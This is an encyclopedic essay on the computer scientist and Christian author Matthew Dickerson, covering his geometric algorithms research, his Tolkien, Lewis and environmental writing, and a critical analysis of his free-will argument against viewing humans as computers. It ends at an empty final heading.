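# Matthew Dickerson, computer scientist and Christian author

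## Education and work as a computer scientist

Matthew T. Dickerson is an American computer scientist and author who has taught at Middlebury College in Vermont since 1989. Besides research papers on algorithms, he has written novels, studies of J. R. R. Tolkien and C. S. Lewis, and books on rivers and fly fishing. He is a Christian, and in *The Mind and the Machine* (2011) he argues that human beings are not complex computers. Philosophers and theologians have often argued something similar, but Dickerson's case draws extra interest because he designs algorithms professionally, so critics can hardly attribute his doubts to unfamiliarity with computers.

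An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that turns an input into an output; long division is an example. The Inklings were the Oxford circle of writers that included Tolkien and Lewis. Physicalism is the view that everything real, including the human mind, is physical, while dualism is the view that a person is or has something non-physical as well as a body. A note in the *Featured Interview* with Dickerson from AI and Faith, an organisation that discusses AI from the standpoint of religious traditions, defines physicalism more narrowly, as the view that humans are essentially complex computing machines. Someone can think the brain is entirely physical and still doubt that it works like a computer, so an argument against the computer comparison does not automatically refute physicalism in the broader sense.

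### Dartmouth and Cornell

Dickerson's middle and high school teachers thought he should concentrate on mathematics and science. According to the online magazine Fellowship and Fairydust, their opinion made him less confident about showing people his stories and influenced his choice of subject at college. He kept writing, and first received encouragement at Dartmouth College, while he was studying *Paradise Lost*.

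Dickerson graduated from Dartmouth in 1985, but accounts differ on what he studied there. *Outdoor columnist Matthew Dickerson reflects on writing*, a profile in the Addison Independent, the Vermont newspaper that carries his column, gives his degree as English. Fellowship and Fairydust reports that he studied computer science and mathematics, and took as many writing and literature classes as he could in his senior year. Dartmouth College's *Alumni Professors*, the computer science department's list of its graduates who became professors, supports the second account by including "Matt Dickerson, '85". A few people on that list were mathematics majors, because Dartmouth had no computer science major until the late 1970s or early 1980s, but this is less of a concern for a 1985 graduate. He therefore more likely studied computer science, probably with mathematics, and his senior-year literature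 courses might explain why the newspaper gave his degree as English.

Dickerson wrote his doctoral thesis in computer science at Cornell University under Dexter Kozen, another Dartmouth graduate, and finished in 1989. He also took graduate classes in Old English with Robert Farrell, who had studied at Oxford and known Tolkien. He spent a semester translating *Beowulf*, and an episode in the poem later gave him the plot of his first novel. He might have changed fields, but his graduate adviser in English warned him that American universities would award about 100 doctorates in medieval literature that year, with only four job openings expected in the field. The adviser told him to keep up his writing and his passion for literature, but not to count on an academic job.

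### Middlebury

Dickerson moved from Cornell to Middlebury College in the summer of 1989 and rose from assistant to associate to full professor, according to a college profile marking his 25 years of service. By the time of the profile, he also directed the New England Young Writers Conference at Bread Loaf and was about to begin three years as faculty head of Cook Commons, one of the college's residential communities. His regular teaching has included introductory courses. In the autumn of 2003, according to Middlebury's catalogue page *Matthew Dickerson*, he lectured in one 100-level and one 300-level computer science course and taught three lab sections of the 100-level course.

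Dickerson told AI and Faith that he had also written, read and taught a good deal about environmental ethics. In the Middlebury College profile, he said that John Elder, a nature writer on the faculty, had inspired him as a teacher and writer, and that colleagues including the climate writer Bill McKibben had encouraged his writing.

Dickerson was still Professor of Computer Science at Middlebury College in 2026. The college's *Faculty and Staff* page lists office hours for him on three days a week that winter.

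### From polynomials to points

The thesis, *The Functional Decomposition of Polynomials*, belongs to symbolic computation, in which a computer manipulates formulas exactly instead of approximating them with numbers. To decompose a polynomial is to write it as one simpler polynomial applied to the result of another. For example, x⁴ + 6x² + 10 equals (x² + 3)² + 1, so it decomposes into h(x) = x² + 3 followed by g(y) = y² + 1. In a 1993 paper, Dickerson showed that a general form of the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for a huge family of problems that have no known fast algorithm. Such results concern how quickly the work grows with the size of the input and don't bear directly on whether a mind is a machine.

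By 1990 he was publishing in computational geometry, the study of algorithms for problems about points, lines and shapes. The csauthors database, in its publication list *Matthew Dickerson*, credits him with at least 48 papers between 1989 and 2015, most of them geometric. (One or two, such as an article on digital forensics, look like the work of a namesake.)

Many of these papers concern Voronoi diagrams. A Voronoi diagram divides the plane into regions, one for each of a set of points called "sites", so that everywhere in a region is closer to its own site than to any other. If the sites are post offices, each region is the area for which one office is the nearest. In the abstract of a talk for a CRA-W/CDC workshop in 2009, Dickerson mentioned uses in astronomy, crystallography, rainfall modelling and archaeology. He explained the diagram in the talk by adding a dimension. Plotting the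 distance from one site as a height above every spot on the plane produces a cone standing on its tip. When every site has a cone and the cones are viewed from underneath, the cone visible at each spot belongs to the nearest site, and the lines where visible cones meet are the borders of the diagram.

### Nearest neighbours without checking every pair

Suppose a map shows 1,000 points and someone wants to find the closest pair. The obvious algorithm measures the distance between every two points. Each point has 999 possible partners, so counting each pair once gives 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 distances. A million points would require about 500 billion, most of them between points that are far apart.

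In *Simple Algorithms for Enumerating Interpoint Distances and Finding K Nearest Neighbors* (1992), Dickerson, Drysdale and Sack avoided measuring the distance between every pair of points by working from a Delaunay triangulation. This joins the points into triangles so that the circle through the three corners of any triangle has no other point inside it. One of the edges always joins the closest pair, and a triangulation of 1,000 points has at most 2,994 edges, so finding that pair requires measuring fewer than 3,000 distances.

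Finding the second, third and later neighbours of a point takes one more fact. If two points p and q share no edge, then q shares an edge with some other point that is closer to p than q is. Otherwise p would lie in q's Voronoi region, but p lies in its own. Now let q be the second-nearest point to p. Only p's nearest neighbour is closer, so q shares an edge with either p or that neighbour. By the same reasoning, the third-nearest point shares an edge with p or one of the first two, and so on. A search can therefore start with the six or so points that share an edge with p, take the closest, add the points that share an edge with it to the list of candidates, and repeat, without examining the far side of the map.

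Dickerson and colleagues gave these running times, where n is the number of points:

| Task | Running time |
|---|---|
| List the k smallest distances in the whole set, in order | O(n log n + k log k) |
| Find the k nearest neighbours of every point | O(n log n + kn log k) |

The O means that the time grows no faster than a constant multiple of the expression in brackets. With 1,000 points and k = 10, n log n is roughly 10,000 (taking logarithms to base 2) and k log k is about 33. The notation drops constant factors, so these are not exact step counts, but comparing them with 499,500 gives a rough idea of the time saved. The gain depends on k being small, since listing all 499,500 distances in order still requires finding every one.

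Other researchers were working on the same problem. In May 1992 Lenhof and Smid (1992), in *Enumerating the k closest pairs optimally*, credited Dickerson and Drysdale with the ordered result for the plane and reduced the time to O(n log n + k) in any fixed number of dimensions. Their algorithm returns the pairs unsorted, however, and sorting k pairs takes k log k time, so both methods have the same time bound for producing an ordered list in the plane.

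Dickerson also applied the idea of taking pairs in order of length to the greedy triangulation, which is built by repeatedly adding the shortest edge that crosses none of those already there. An algorithm can generate pairs from the shortest upwards and may finish before it reaches the longest. Dickerson found that this works fairly well for n points scattered evenly over a disk, stopping after a number of pairs proportional to n^(4/3). It fails in a region with a flat side, because some long edges run close to the boundary and the algorithm has to generate on the order of n² pairs to reach them. In *Fast Greedy Triangulation Algorithms* (1994), Dickerson, Drysdale and colleagues solved this by generating only pairs that are short or have both ends near the boundary, and by discarding most of those with a quick test. This reduced the expected time for evenly scattered points to O(n log n).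 They acknowledged that a rival algorithm was faster in theory for points in a square, but nobody had implemented it, and they thought their own simpler method was preferable for most problems of practical size. The 1992 paper also favoured methods that are practical to implement.

Interest in the neighbour search lasted longer. Eppstein, in *Publications with Matt Dickerson*, lists seven papers that he and Dickerson wrote together. The first combines the 1992 method with two others to find near neighbours in higher dimensions. When a subscriber to a geometry mailing list asked about searching for neighbours by walking along Delaunay edges, Hershberger (2002), in *Nearest Neighbor searching with Delaunay*, referred him to the papers by Dickerson and Drysdale. Researchers are still developing Delaunay-based search. Wang, Xin and Tu (2026), in *Delaunay-Based Nearest Neighbor Search with Grid-Accelerated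 Queries and Parallel Construction*, doubled the query speed of one such method and made its construction ten times faster. The method suits data from the surface of a 3D object, where searches using the usual tree structures waste time on empty space.

### Copying a database one question at a time

Dickerson, Eppstein and Goodrich later used the same geometry in *Cloning Voronoi Diagrams via Retroactive Data Structures* (2010). They considered a coffee chain whose website tells customers the location of the nearest shop, and studied how many queries a competitor would need to find every shop if it could only use the website as a customer does.

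A competitor's program can locate a chain's shops with surprisingly few queries, each of which returns the shop nearest to a chosen spot. The program sweeps a line down the map, building a Voronoi diagram from the shops it has found so far, and runs a query at each corner of this draft diagram. If the result is a shop already on the list, the corner is correct. If it is a new shop, the program backs up, corrects the diagram and continues. Each query either confirms part of the true diagram or uncovers something new, so the total number of queries is proportional to the number of shops. Dickerson and colleagues proved that 3n queries can be enough for n shops, or 3,000 for a chain of 1,000. An older method, adapted to this problem, would have needed 7n − 5, or 6,995.

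The website can make copying harder by returning less information. If it returns only the distance to the nearest shop and a label for it, the competitor can still make an exact copy. If it returns only the label, the competitor cannot make an exact copy or be certain how many shops there are, but can still make a close approximation.

### Modelling, teaching and artificial intelligence

From about 2011, most of Dickerson's computing publications were about education. Several deal with NetLogo, a programming environment for agent-based modelling, in which a program gives simple rules to many "agents", such as foxes and rabbits, and the user watches how the whole population behaves. Dickerson has applied such models to ecology, and in his conference papers he discussed using them to teach introductory courses and attract students to computing. He has also included ethics in several of his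 computing classes.

In an interview with AI and Faith after ChatGPT's release, Dickerson said, "I have never taught an AI class or done research in AI." He said he was perhaps slightly ahead of "an average bystander" on the technical side of designing or evaluating AI systems, but had done a fair amount of research, writing and teaching in the philosophy of mind. He has advised the organisation since October 2019, according to AI and Faith's *Matthew Dickerson*, though he described his role as mostly that of an observer.

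Dickerson's professional authority covers less of the subject than his job title might suggest. He is a specialist in what an algorithm is and what it takes to prove that one works, but by his own account he is close to a layman on what current AI systems can do. He holds, though others dispute it, that whether a computer can reason is a philosophical question that no particular AI system can settle. If he is right, his inexperience in AI research matters little, but his doctorate in computer science also adds little weight to his view. If the behaviour of actual systems does count as evidence, his inexperience matters more, because he has never worked in the field he is judging.

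## Free choice and care for nature in his literary and outdoor writing

Most of Dickerson's books have nothing to do with computing. They include novels, criticism, fishing books and a biography of the folk-rock musician Mark Heard. The Chrysostom Society, a group of Christian writers to which he belongs, lists 18 of them up to 2021 in its bibliography, *Matthew Dickerson*, and he has since published at least two more. Two ideas recur in these books: that people really choose between good and evil, and that they have a duty to look after a natural world they don't own. Both ideas also appear in *The Mind and the Machine*.

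### Moral victory in Middle-earth

Dickerson published *Following Gandalf* in 2003, while Peter Jackson's films of *The Lord of the Rings* were in cinemas. Tolkien's story is about a war against Sauron, a tyrant who has lost a magic ring that holds much of his power. Sauron's enemies could use the Ring against him, but it corrupts anyone who uses it, so a hobbit called Frodo sets out to destroy it.

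Some critics have accused Tolkien of glorifying war. Dickerson replies that Tolkien describes battles with restraint and admires characters more for how they behave in them than for winning. A moral victory means doing right under pressure to do wrong, and it can be achieved even by someone who loses the war. For example, Faramir, a captain whose city is close to defeat, tells Frodo that he would not pick up the Ring if he found it by the road, even if he alone could save the city by using it. When he later learns that Frodo is carrying it, he lets him go. The philosopher David O'Hara, reviewing *Following Gandalf* in Books & Culture (*The Doom of Choice*, 2004), complained that Jackson's films show little of the moral character that sustains Faramir, because Jackson equates power with force.

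Tolkien's plot makes moral victory look easier than it might be. Frodo spares the treacherous Gollum, and at the end, when Frodo can't bring himself to destroy the Ring, Gollum seizes it and falls with it into the fire. Frodo's mercy therefore also leads to victory in the war. This doesn't refute Dickerson, because Frodo couldn't have known how things would turn out, but readers never see a case in which mercy means losing everything.

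Dickerson holds that moral victory requires free will. If Faramir could not have taken the Ring, it is hard to see why he deserves praise for refusing it. In the opening chapters of *Following Gandalf*, Dickerson therefore disputes the views of the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the anthropologist Ruth Benedict. He argues against determinism, the view that earlier states of the world and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, and moral relativism, the view that right and wrong vary with the person or culture. He calls the human situation "the doom of choice", using "doom" in its old sense of fate. People can't avoid moral conflict, but they are free to decide how to act in it.

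Dickerson applies this idea to the Council of Elrond, where elves, dwarves, men and hobbits meet to decide what to do with the Ring and conclude that someone must carry it into Sauron's country to destroy it. Nobody speaks for some time, and then Frodo says he will take it. According to Stege's *Tolkien's Theme*, Dickerson grants that destiny seems to hang over Frodo from the moment he inherits the Ring, but insists that Frodo still volunteers. Dickerson writes that "a free choice is exactly what makes Frodo a hero".

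The scene is less clear-cut than that. Frodo is surprised to hear himself speak, as if another will were using his voice, and Elrond thinks the task was appointed for Frodo. But Elrond refuses to impose it, and says that Frodo's choice is right if he makes it freely. Tolkien seems to want both destiny and freedom. Destiny in his story is closer to a creator's purpose than to the laws of physics, but a similar question arises about determinism. Compatibilists, who hold that an act can be both determined and free, could say that Frodo acts freely because nobody forces him and the decision comes from his own character, even if earlier causes made him the sort of hobbit who would decide that way. The scene supports the claim that heroism needs choice, but it doesn't settle whether earlier causes must leave that choice open.

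Middle-earth is also fiction, and a novelist can invent free characters whether or not real people are free. According to O'Hara, Dickerson presents Tolkien's stories as a more interesting and compelling account of human life than the one determinists and relativists offer. That may be a reason to suspect that determinists have left something out, but it doesn't prove them wrong.

### Reviews and the second edition

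O'Hara called *Following Gandalf* timely and praised Dickerson's mastery of Tolkien's work. He was not a neutral judge, since Schlickeisen reports in *Dickerson tackles Homer, Harry Potter*, an article in Middlebury's student newspaper, that the two men had been close friends since O'Hara was an undergraduate at the college and later wrote several books together. O'Hara's main criticism was that Dickerson knows too much and keeps raising new subjects only to move on. Publishers Weekly's anonymous review, *Following Gandalf*, made a similar complaint less kindly. The reviewer found the argument about war cogent and the account of the Ring's power engaging, but thought readers might lose interest in the chapters on free will and moral responsibility, where Dickerson explains very basic concepts with obscure examples from *The Silmarillion*, Tolkien's collection of early legends.

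*A Hobbit Journey* (2012) is a revised and expanded edition of *Following Gandalf*. Baker Publishing Group's page for the book lists new material on torture, social justice and the importance of the body. Four of the ten chapters concern the ethics of war. Dickerson compares how different sides in Tolkien's stories treat their prisoners, and concludes that Tolkien rules out torture even when the information gained might save lives. He has also lectured on this question, using the scene in which the wizard Gandalf interrogates Gollum.

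Reviewers disagreed about whether the expansion helped. Donald T. Williams, in an extract reprinted by Baker Publishing Group, thought the new material was worthwhile and rounded out the discussion. A reviewer for Faith Magazine thought Dickerson had made the mistake of trying to say everything he had ever wanted to say about Tolkien.

The notes to Pints With Jack's *Narnia Month*, a 2025 podcast episode with Dickerson, list *A Hobbit Journey* as a finalist for the Mythopoeic Society's prize for scholarship on the Inklings, but this is probably the wrong edition. The society's *Mythopoeic Awards* (2004) and *Mythopoeic Awards* (2005) instead list the earlier edition, *Following Gandalf*, as a finalist in both years. John Garth won in 2004 with *Tolkien and the Great War*, and Janet Brennan Croft won in 2005. A science fiction awards database also records two nominations for *Following Gandalf*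 and none for *A Hobbit Journey* in its entry *Matthew Dickerson*, last updated in 2014.

### Stewardship in Tolkien and Lewis

Dickerson connects free choice with care for nature by claiming that people can't choose whether to be responsible for the earth, only how to carry out that responsibility. In *Ents, Elves, and Eriador* (2006), he and his friend Jonathan Evans, who teaches medieval literature at the University of Georgia, take this idea from Gandalf. Gandalf tells the leaders of the war that they can't control everything that will happen in the world, but must deal with the evil of their own time so that those who come later have clean soil to farm.

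Dickerson and Evans call Tolkien's position "Christian stewardship". A steward in their sense holds the land in trust and must care for it unselfishly. They reject the use of the word as a cover for exploiting natural resources. Dickerson traces his own interest to the second chapter of Genesis, in which God puts the first man in a garden to look after it. He told Pints With Jack that the Hebrew verb there, *shamar*, means to keep and guard, and that biblical writers often use it for God's care of Israel. Some environmentalists blame Christianity for much of the damage people have done to nature. Dickerson and Evans answer that the Christian belief in a good creation gives people a reason to protect it, and that Tolkien had worked this out before the modern environmental movement began.

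Dickerson and Evans's most original contribution is to divide care for land into three kinds. Tolkien's hobbits practise agriculture, growing food sustainably. His elves practise horticulture, tending plants for their beauty. The Ents, giant tree-like beings who guard the forests, practise "feraculture", a word Dickerson and Evans coined from the Latin for "wild". They use this scheme to address the disagreement between conservationists, who favour careful use of land, such as sustainable forestry, and strict preservationists, who regard a managed forest as a poor substitute for wilderness. Both approaches have a place in Middle-earth, and Dickerson and Evans devote a chapter to the margins where farmland, garden and forest meet.

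For them, the end of *The Lord of the Rings* is an example of stewardship failing and recovering. The hobbits come home to find that Lotho, a fellow hobbit, has turned local farming into an export business, and that their country, the Shire, is in ruins. They drive out those responsible. Then Sam, Frodo's gardener, takes soil given to him by an elf queen and spreads it across the whole Shire instead of saving it for his own garden, and the land recovers.

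Dickerson and Evans conclude that Tolkien was not an environmentalist, because he wrote stories and had no political programme. But they think readers can draw environmental principles from the stories. They say that they themselves came to environmentalism through Tolkien, whom they first read as adolescents.

Patrick Curry, who has also written on Tolkien and nature, reviewed the book in *Ents, Elves and Eriador* (Curry 2007), a seven-page piece for the journal *Tolkien Studies*. His review was negative overall, but he called the book "a major new contribution" to its subject and described the division into agriculture, horticulture and feraculture as ingenious and useful. Barnes & Noble quotes only the praise on its sales page. Evans deserves at least half the credit for the part Curry liked, since he drafted the chapters on the hobbits, elves and Ents. Dickerson drafted the introduction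 and the chapters on stewardship, environmental destruction and what readers can do about it. Each then revised the other's work.

A reader might doubt that stewardship is the right model for Middle-earth, because stewards are in charge of what they look after, whereas Tolkien's Ents speak, deliberate and go to war on behalf of trees. *All worthy things* (2021), in the journal *Mythlore*, builds on Dickerson and Evans but puts more weight on this side of Tolkien, arguing that he treats plants, animals and even rivers as persons who can make moral choices. If so, people owe them something closer to what they owe a neighbour. Dickerson and Evans also say that Tolkien's ethic rests on values that no culture invented, and they regard this as probably its most important feature. Someone without religious belief can adopt most of their practical advice, as they acknowledge, but would need another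 account of whom or what a steward answers to.

In 2009 Dickerson and O'Hara published a companion study of C. S. Lewis, *Narnia and the Fields of Arbol*. The bookseller Pen and Sword describes it as the first book on Lewis's view of nature. It covers the Narnia stories, the three science fiction novels about a scholar named Ransom, and Lewis's essays and letters, and compares Lewis with environmental writers such as Wendell Berry and Aldo Leopold. In his summary for Pints With Jack, Dickerson said that in both series a civilisation's decline begins with people cutting down forests to sell the timber abroad. He also pointed to a scene on the planet Perelandra, where Ransom tastes a fruit better than anything on Earth and decides it would be wrong to gorge on it. Dickerson attributes Lewis's attitude to his conversion. Lewis had thought little of the physical world as an atheist, judging by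 his letters, but as a Christian he came to see it as good and purposefully made.

Dickerson wrote about Narnia again in *Aslan's Breath*, his newest book when he recorded the podcast in 2025. Hebrew and Greek each use one word for both "breath" and "spirit", and he argues that the breath of the lion Aslan represents the Holy Spirit. He extends this interpretation to the air of Narnia, which revives the people who arrive there.

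### Rivers and trout

Dickerson has also written about real places. When the Addison Independent profiled him shortly after he published *The Voices of Rivers* (2019), he had been writing its outdoor column for 21 years. "We all live downstream," he told the newspaper, explaining that rivers connect many ways of life and that he notices this more when he is beside one. He also said that fly fishing makes him more attentive and lets him reach people who would never read an essay about nature.

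Trout suit this purpose because they need cold, clean water, so they suffer quickly when people pollute a stream or clear the trees that shade it. *Downstream* (2014), which he wrote with O'Hara, is about brook trout in the Appalachian Mountains, and he wrote about their future again in *A Tale of Three Rivers* (2018). For *Trout in the Desert* (2015), he went to the hot American Southwest. The page *Matthew Dickerson* on a book-promotion site describes a route from small mountain streams in New Mexico to the Colorado River at the head of the Grand Canyon, and on to the Texas Hill Country. A dam keeps the Colorado cold enough for trout there by releasing water from deep in a reservoir, but the cold water harms native fish that evolved in a warmer river.

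*The Voices of Rivers* draws on Dickerson's fishing trips to Alaska and two month-long stays as artist-in-residence, at Glacier National Park in Montana in June 2017 and Acadia National Park in Maine in May 2018. On a typical day he made coffee, took a short hike and sat by the water for an hour or two, listening and watching, before writing. He wrote first drafts on the spot, then waited for a day too wet or cold to be outside to ask himself what he had learned. Only 50 to 60 per cent of the writing went into the book. He spent part of the summer of 2022 in a cabin as artist-in-residence for Alaska State Parks. The biography *Matthew Dickerson*, from the Christian audio magazine Mars Hill Audio, also lists a joint residency with O'Hara at the Spring Creek Project, a programme for environmental writers.

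His later nature writing includes *A Fine Spotted Trout on Corral Creek* (2021), about native cutthroat trout in the northern Rockies, and *Birds in the Sky, Fish in the Sea*, in which he treats paying attention to creation as a way of worshipping its creator. He therefore also has a religious reason for the habit he described to the newspaper, of sitting still and watching before he writes.

### Novels and the company of writers

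Dickerson and O'Hara's first book together was *From Homer to Harry Potter* (2006), a guide to myth and fantasy. They argue that readers can't fully understand modern fantasy without the older works behind it. Dickerson prepared mainly by rereading those older works, including the Icelandic Eddas and versions of the legend of Siegfried. He told Schlickeisen that he would have preferred a less trendy title, but that the publisher's choice would probably help sales.

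Some members of the Chrysostom Society enjoyed the book and invited him to read from it at one of their weekends. He didn't know they were considering him for membership. Writers founded the society in the 1980s to encourage good craft in spiritual literature, and its members have included the novelist Madeleine L'Engle and the pastor Eugene Peterson. Dickerson later became its vice president and contributed to its 2023 collection, *A Radiant Birth*. In 2002 he also became director of the New England Young Writers' Conference, an annual four-day event for high school students. He has since stepped down.

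His own fiction began with medieval poetry. In *Beowulf*, a poet sings of a battle between the Danes and their host Finn, king of the Frisians. The episode leaves much of the story untold, and Dickerson, who translated the poem at Cornell, filled in the rest in *The Finnsburg Encounter* (1991). He had to keep the poem's ending but could invent characters and events leading up to it. The sequel, *The Rood and the Torc* (2014), follows Finn's son.

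The three volumes of *The Daegmon War* (2015–2017) are set in a world Dickerson invented. In the first, according to LibraryThing's *Mr. Matthew Dickerson*, a young woman named Elynna leads a small band against an ancient enemy, and their own king turns his armies on them. Like Tolkien's heroes, they resist with little chance of military victory.

Dickerson says he writes novels to find out what he needs to learn, not to promote the ideas in his criticism. "I don't start with a message I want to get across," he told Fellowship and Fairydust, adding that doing so would be disastrous. His characters sometimes respond to events in ways he hadn't expected. He does think about what worldview a story might convey, though, and in *A Hobbit Journey* he claims that every work of literature reflects its author's philosophy. If so, his belief in free choice would show in his novels even if he never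 meant to put it there.

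## The case against the human machine

Dickerson told AI and Faith that he draws on both computing and literature in his work on the philosophy of mind, much of which led to his book *The Mind and the Machine*. In the book, he argues against the view that people are complex computers. His argument rests largely on free choice, which he thinks no such machine could have.

Dickerson gave a more personal reason for writing it in *Biochemical Machines or God's Image Bearers?*, an essay about the workplace for The High Calling. He thinks that even Christians, who officially reject the idea that people are machines, absorb it from the culture around them, partly because it is convenient. He admits that when he fails morally, he would much rather blame the circumstances that shaped him than take responsibility. He also warns managers against thinking like Tompkins, a councillor in Tolkien's story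 "Leaf by Niggle", who dismisses a painter as useless to society and supposes he might have made "a serviceable cog".

Dickerson has stated some of the links between the book and his earlier work. In the same essay he says that free will and moral responsibility make Tolkien's stories heroic, which is close to what he had argued in *Following Gandalf*. His chapter on ecology, *Naturalism and Nature* (2017), quotes the study of Narnia that he wrote with O'Hara. Other links are inferences. His books on stewardship probably shaped the later chapter on the value of creation. His work on algorithms probably shaped his picture of a computer, since he describes a processor as carrying out its instructions with no objective of its own, as an algorithm designer might well do.

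### Editions, plan and opponents

Brazos Press published the book in 2011. Wipf and Stock reissued it in 2016 and Lutterworth Press brought out a British edition in 2017. Dickerson updated at least the opening, since the *Introduction* (2017) mentions films from 2014 and 2015.

*The Mind and the Machine* has two matching halves, according to the chapter list on the website of its publisher, Lutterworth Press. After an opening chapter, the first half covers what physicalism implies for creativity and heroism, ecology, and reason and science. The second half returns to each subject from a Christian point of view and ends with a chapter called "The Integrated Person". Dickerson compares the consequences of living by each view. He says he won't present evidence for or against God or naturalism, the view that nothing exists beyond the natural world. A view can have terrible consequences and still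 be true, so he also asks readers whether those consequences "ring true" to them, and much of his argument depends on their answers.

Dickerson has five main opponents. Ray Kurzweil, an engineer and inventor, expects human and machine intelligence to merge. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he predicts that by the end of this century people will be able to move their minds into computers: "We will be software, not hardware." As Dickerson was finishing the first edition of his book, he learned that the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt had started an organisation with similar aims in his Vermont town of fewer than 4,000 people.

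The psychologist B. F. Skinner argued in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* that people believe in an "autonomous man" only because they don't yet know what causes behaviour. Dickerson also discusses the biologist Richard Dawkins, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and Bertrand Russell, whom he had already disputed in *Following Gandalf*. According to Calvin University's catalogue entry for *The Mind and the Machine*, the works he discusses are Dawkins's *The God Delusion* and Dennett's *Consciousness Explained*.

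These men don't share one theory of the mind. Skinner wanted to explain behavior by a person's surroundings alone, without mentioning purposes or feelings. Kurzweil thinks of a mind as a pattern of computation that could run on a chip as well as in a brain. An argument that works against one of them may not work against another. Dickerson sets aside the philosopher John Searle, who accepts a purely natural world but denies that the mind is reducible to the brain. In a footnote, Dickerson says that this position is hard to hold consistently, but that explaining why is beyond the book's scope.

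### The argument from free will

The argument about free will runs through the first half of the book and comes down to five steps:

1. If physicalism is true, physical causes, perhaps with some chance, fully account for everything a person does.
2. An act that comes about in this way is not free.
3. Creativity, heroism and responsibility for nature require freedom.
4. So if physicalism is true, none of them is real.
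5. Nobody, physicalists included, lives as if they were unreal.

Dickerson takes this as a reason to think physicalism is false.

Suppose a man runs into a burning building, gets a stranger out and dies of his burns. By Dickerson's reasoning, if physicalism is true, the man's brain state and the laws of physics produced the rescue, so he deserves no more credit than a falling branch that breaks a window and lets the stranger escape.

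Most physicalists would accept step 1, which is close to a definition of their view. Many physicists think that some quantum events are truly random, so the rescue may not have been fixed in advance. Dickerson replies that if a random event in the man's brain tipped him towards the fire, that was luck rather than choice, and it made him no freer. In the first four chapters, Dickerson uses "determinism" to mean physicalism, with or without chance.

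That wording leaves out a possible position. Kevin Mitchell, the neuroscientist who wrote *Free Agents*, is a naturalist who thinks evolution gave us free will. He thinks that physical details at the smallest scale don't fully determine the future, and that a living creature, acting as a whole and for its own reasons, can settle what happens. Mitchell may be wrong, but he isn't a determinist and doesn't equate freedom with luck.

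### Dennett and the compatibilists

Step 2 is the most disputed. Compatibilists reject it, including Dennett, who was one of the best known. In *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"* (2017), he defended free will against Harris, a fellow atheist who thinks it is an illusion, and argued that it gives people enough responsibility to justify praise and blame. In Prospect's *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, he said that freedom is a kind of moral competence. He dismissed the idea that a person can choose independently of all earlier causes as "moral levitation".

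On this view, the rescuer at the fire acted freely because he understood the danger, could weigh reasons for and against going in, and went in because he cared about the person inside. He wouldn't have been a hero if someone had hypnotised him or pushed him through the door. That difference remains even if his brain is entirely physical.

AI and Faith's review of *The Mind and the Machine* lists Dennett among physicalists who "make clear that there is no free will under physicalism". This is wrong about Dennett, though the mistake may be the reviewer's rather than Dickerson's. The *Introduction* mentions Dennett only in a footnote, as the subject of an essay by O'Hara. In his High Calling essay, Dickerson correctly calls Dennett a physicalist, but adds that neither Dennett nor the others can live with the implications of what they claim to believe. If the implication is that nobody is free,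 Dennett never accepted it. The choice of *Consciousness Explained* may have contributed to the problem, because Dennett set out his account of free will in other books, *Elbow Room* and *Freedom Evolves*.

Neither the introduction nor the ecology chapter mentions compatibilism. The introduction says that under physicalism, what people do is determined by the laws of physics and randomness, "and not by any will of the individual". Dickerson treats the will and the physical process as explanations that exclude each other. A compatibilist thinks the man's will is part of the physical process. On this view, his caring about the stranger is something his brain does, and without it he would have stayed outside.

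Dickerson has support on this point from philosophers who reject compatibilism. They often argue that nobody controls the distant past or the laws of nature, so if these together fix what we do, we don't control that either. Gregg Caruso, who debates Dennett in *Just Deserts* (Dennett and Caruso 2021), believes that factors beyond our control ultimately produce our actions, and concludes that nobody truly deserves praise or blame. Caruso and Dickerson could agree about what follows if physical causes account for everything, but Caruso accepts that result, while Dickerson takes it as a reason to look for something more than physical causes.

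### What would be lost

Step 3 covers several things that depend on freedom to different degrees. Creativity may hardly need it. A composer's sonata can be original and enjoyable whatever caused her to write it. Heroism depends on freedom more clearly, since the AI and Faith review defines it as freely chosen self-sacrifice for others. On that definition the rescuer can't be a hero without freedom. Someone who shares Caruso's doubts can still say that the rescuer was brave and saved the stranger's life, but not that he *deserves* admiration.

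Dickerson writes much more about responsibility for nature. Suppose a factory empties its waste into a trout stream. In *Naturalism and Nature* he argues that a consistent physicalist has no moral ground for objecting, because under physicalism there are "no morals, no choices, and no others".

Dickerson starts with the word "natural". The nature writer Gary Snyder, whom he admires, counts the products of human action as part of nature and concludes that there is nothing unnatural about toxic waste. Dickerson compares this with a bear relieving itself in the woods, and asks whether readers can believe that a polluted river is natural. He says those who can't have already denied physicalism. But "natural" can mean either "part of the physical world" or "healthy and undisturbed". Smallpox is natural in the first sense, and nobody thinks this makes it good. A physicalist can likewise call the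 waste natural in the first sense and still object to it because it kills fish and makes people ill.

Dickerson also writes that, under strict determinism, we had no more choice about polluting than water has about flowing downhill, and the future of the earth has been settled since the universe began. This makes deciding to clean up the stream sound pointless, but determinism doesn't imply that. Unlike water, the factory's owners can respond to complaints. If they stop dumping, it will be because somebody complained, measured the damage or felt ashamed, and without those causes they would have carried on.

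Dickerson's claim that physicalism leaves "no others" is the most unusual part of the chapter. He asks readers to imagine a volume of air with as many particles as a human body. Both are temporary collections of particles that obey the same laws, so he sees no reason to count one of them as an individual. And if physicalism leaves only one vast system, there is no separate polar bear for anyone to care about. The obvious answer is that a bear, unlike a volume of air, keeps itself warm, heals its wounds, looks for food and feels pain. In a NetLogo model of foxes and rabbits, an example from Dickerson's own teaching, the animals are distinct even though they are all part of one program running on one machine. He could reply that they are distinct only for the person watching the screen. That reply wouldn't work for real bears, which feel hunger whether or not anyone is watching.

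Dickerson considers one objection physicalists might raise, that even if everything is one system, we are part of it and have reason to keep it healthy. He grants this, but asks what "healthy" means. A computer works properly only by the standards of a user, and under physicalism the universe has no user. This is a better argument than the one about the word "natural", though it overlooks a difference between computers and living things. Waste can kill trout, so in a plain sense it is bad for them. But this doesn't explain why anyone is *obliged* to care about trout. Dickerson thinks only a universe with a purpose can supply that obligation. That is an argument about the source of morality, and it would need defending even if everyone agreed that people have free will.

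Dickerson concedes that many leading environmental activists are physicalists, and says he is glad of it. But he claims that physicalism would do far more damage if people followed it consistently. He already sees signs of this in fantasy sports and video games, which draw people away from the physical world. This evidence is thin, and people cut down forests and fouled rivers long before physicalism became popular. Dickerson has also had to answer the charge that Christianity was to blame.

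### Can anyone live as a machine?

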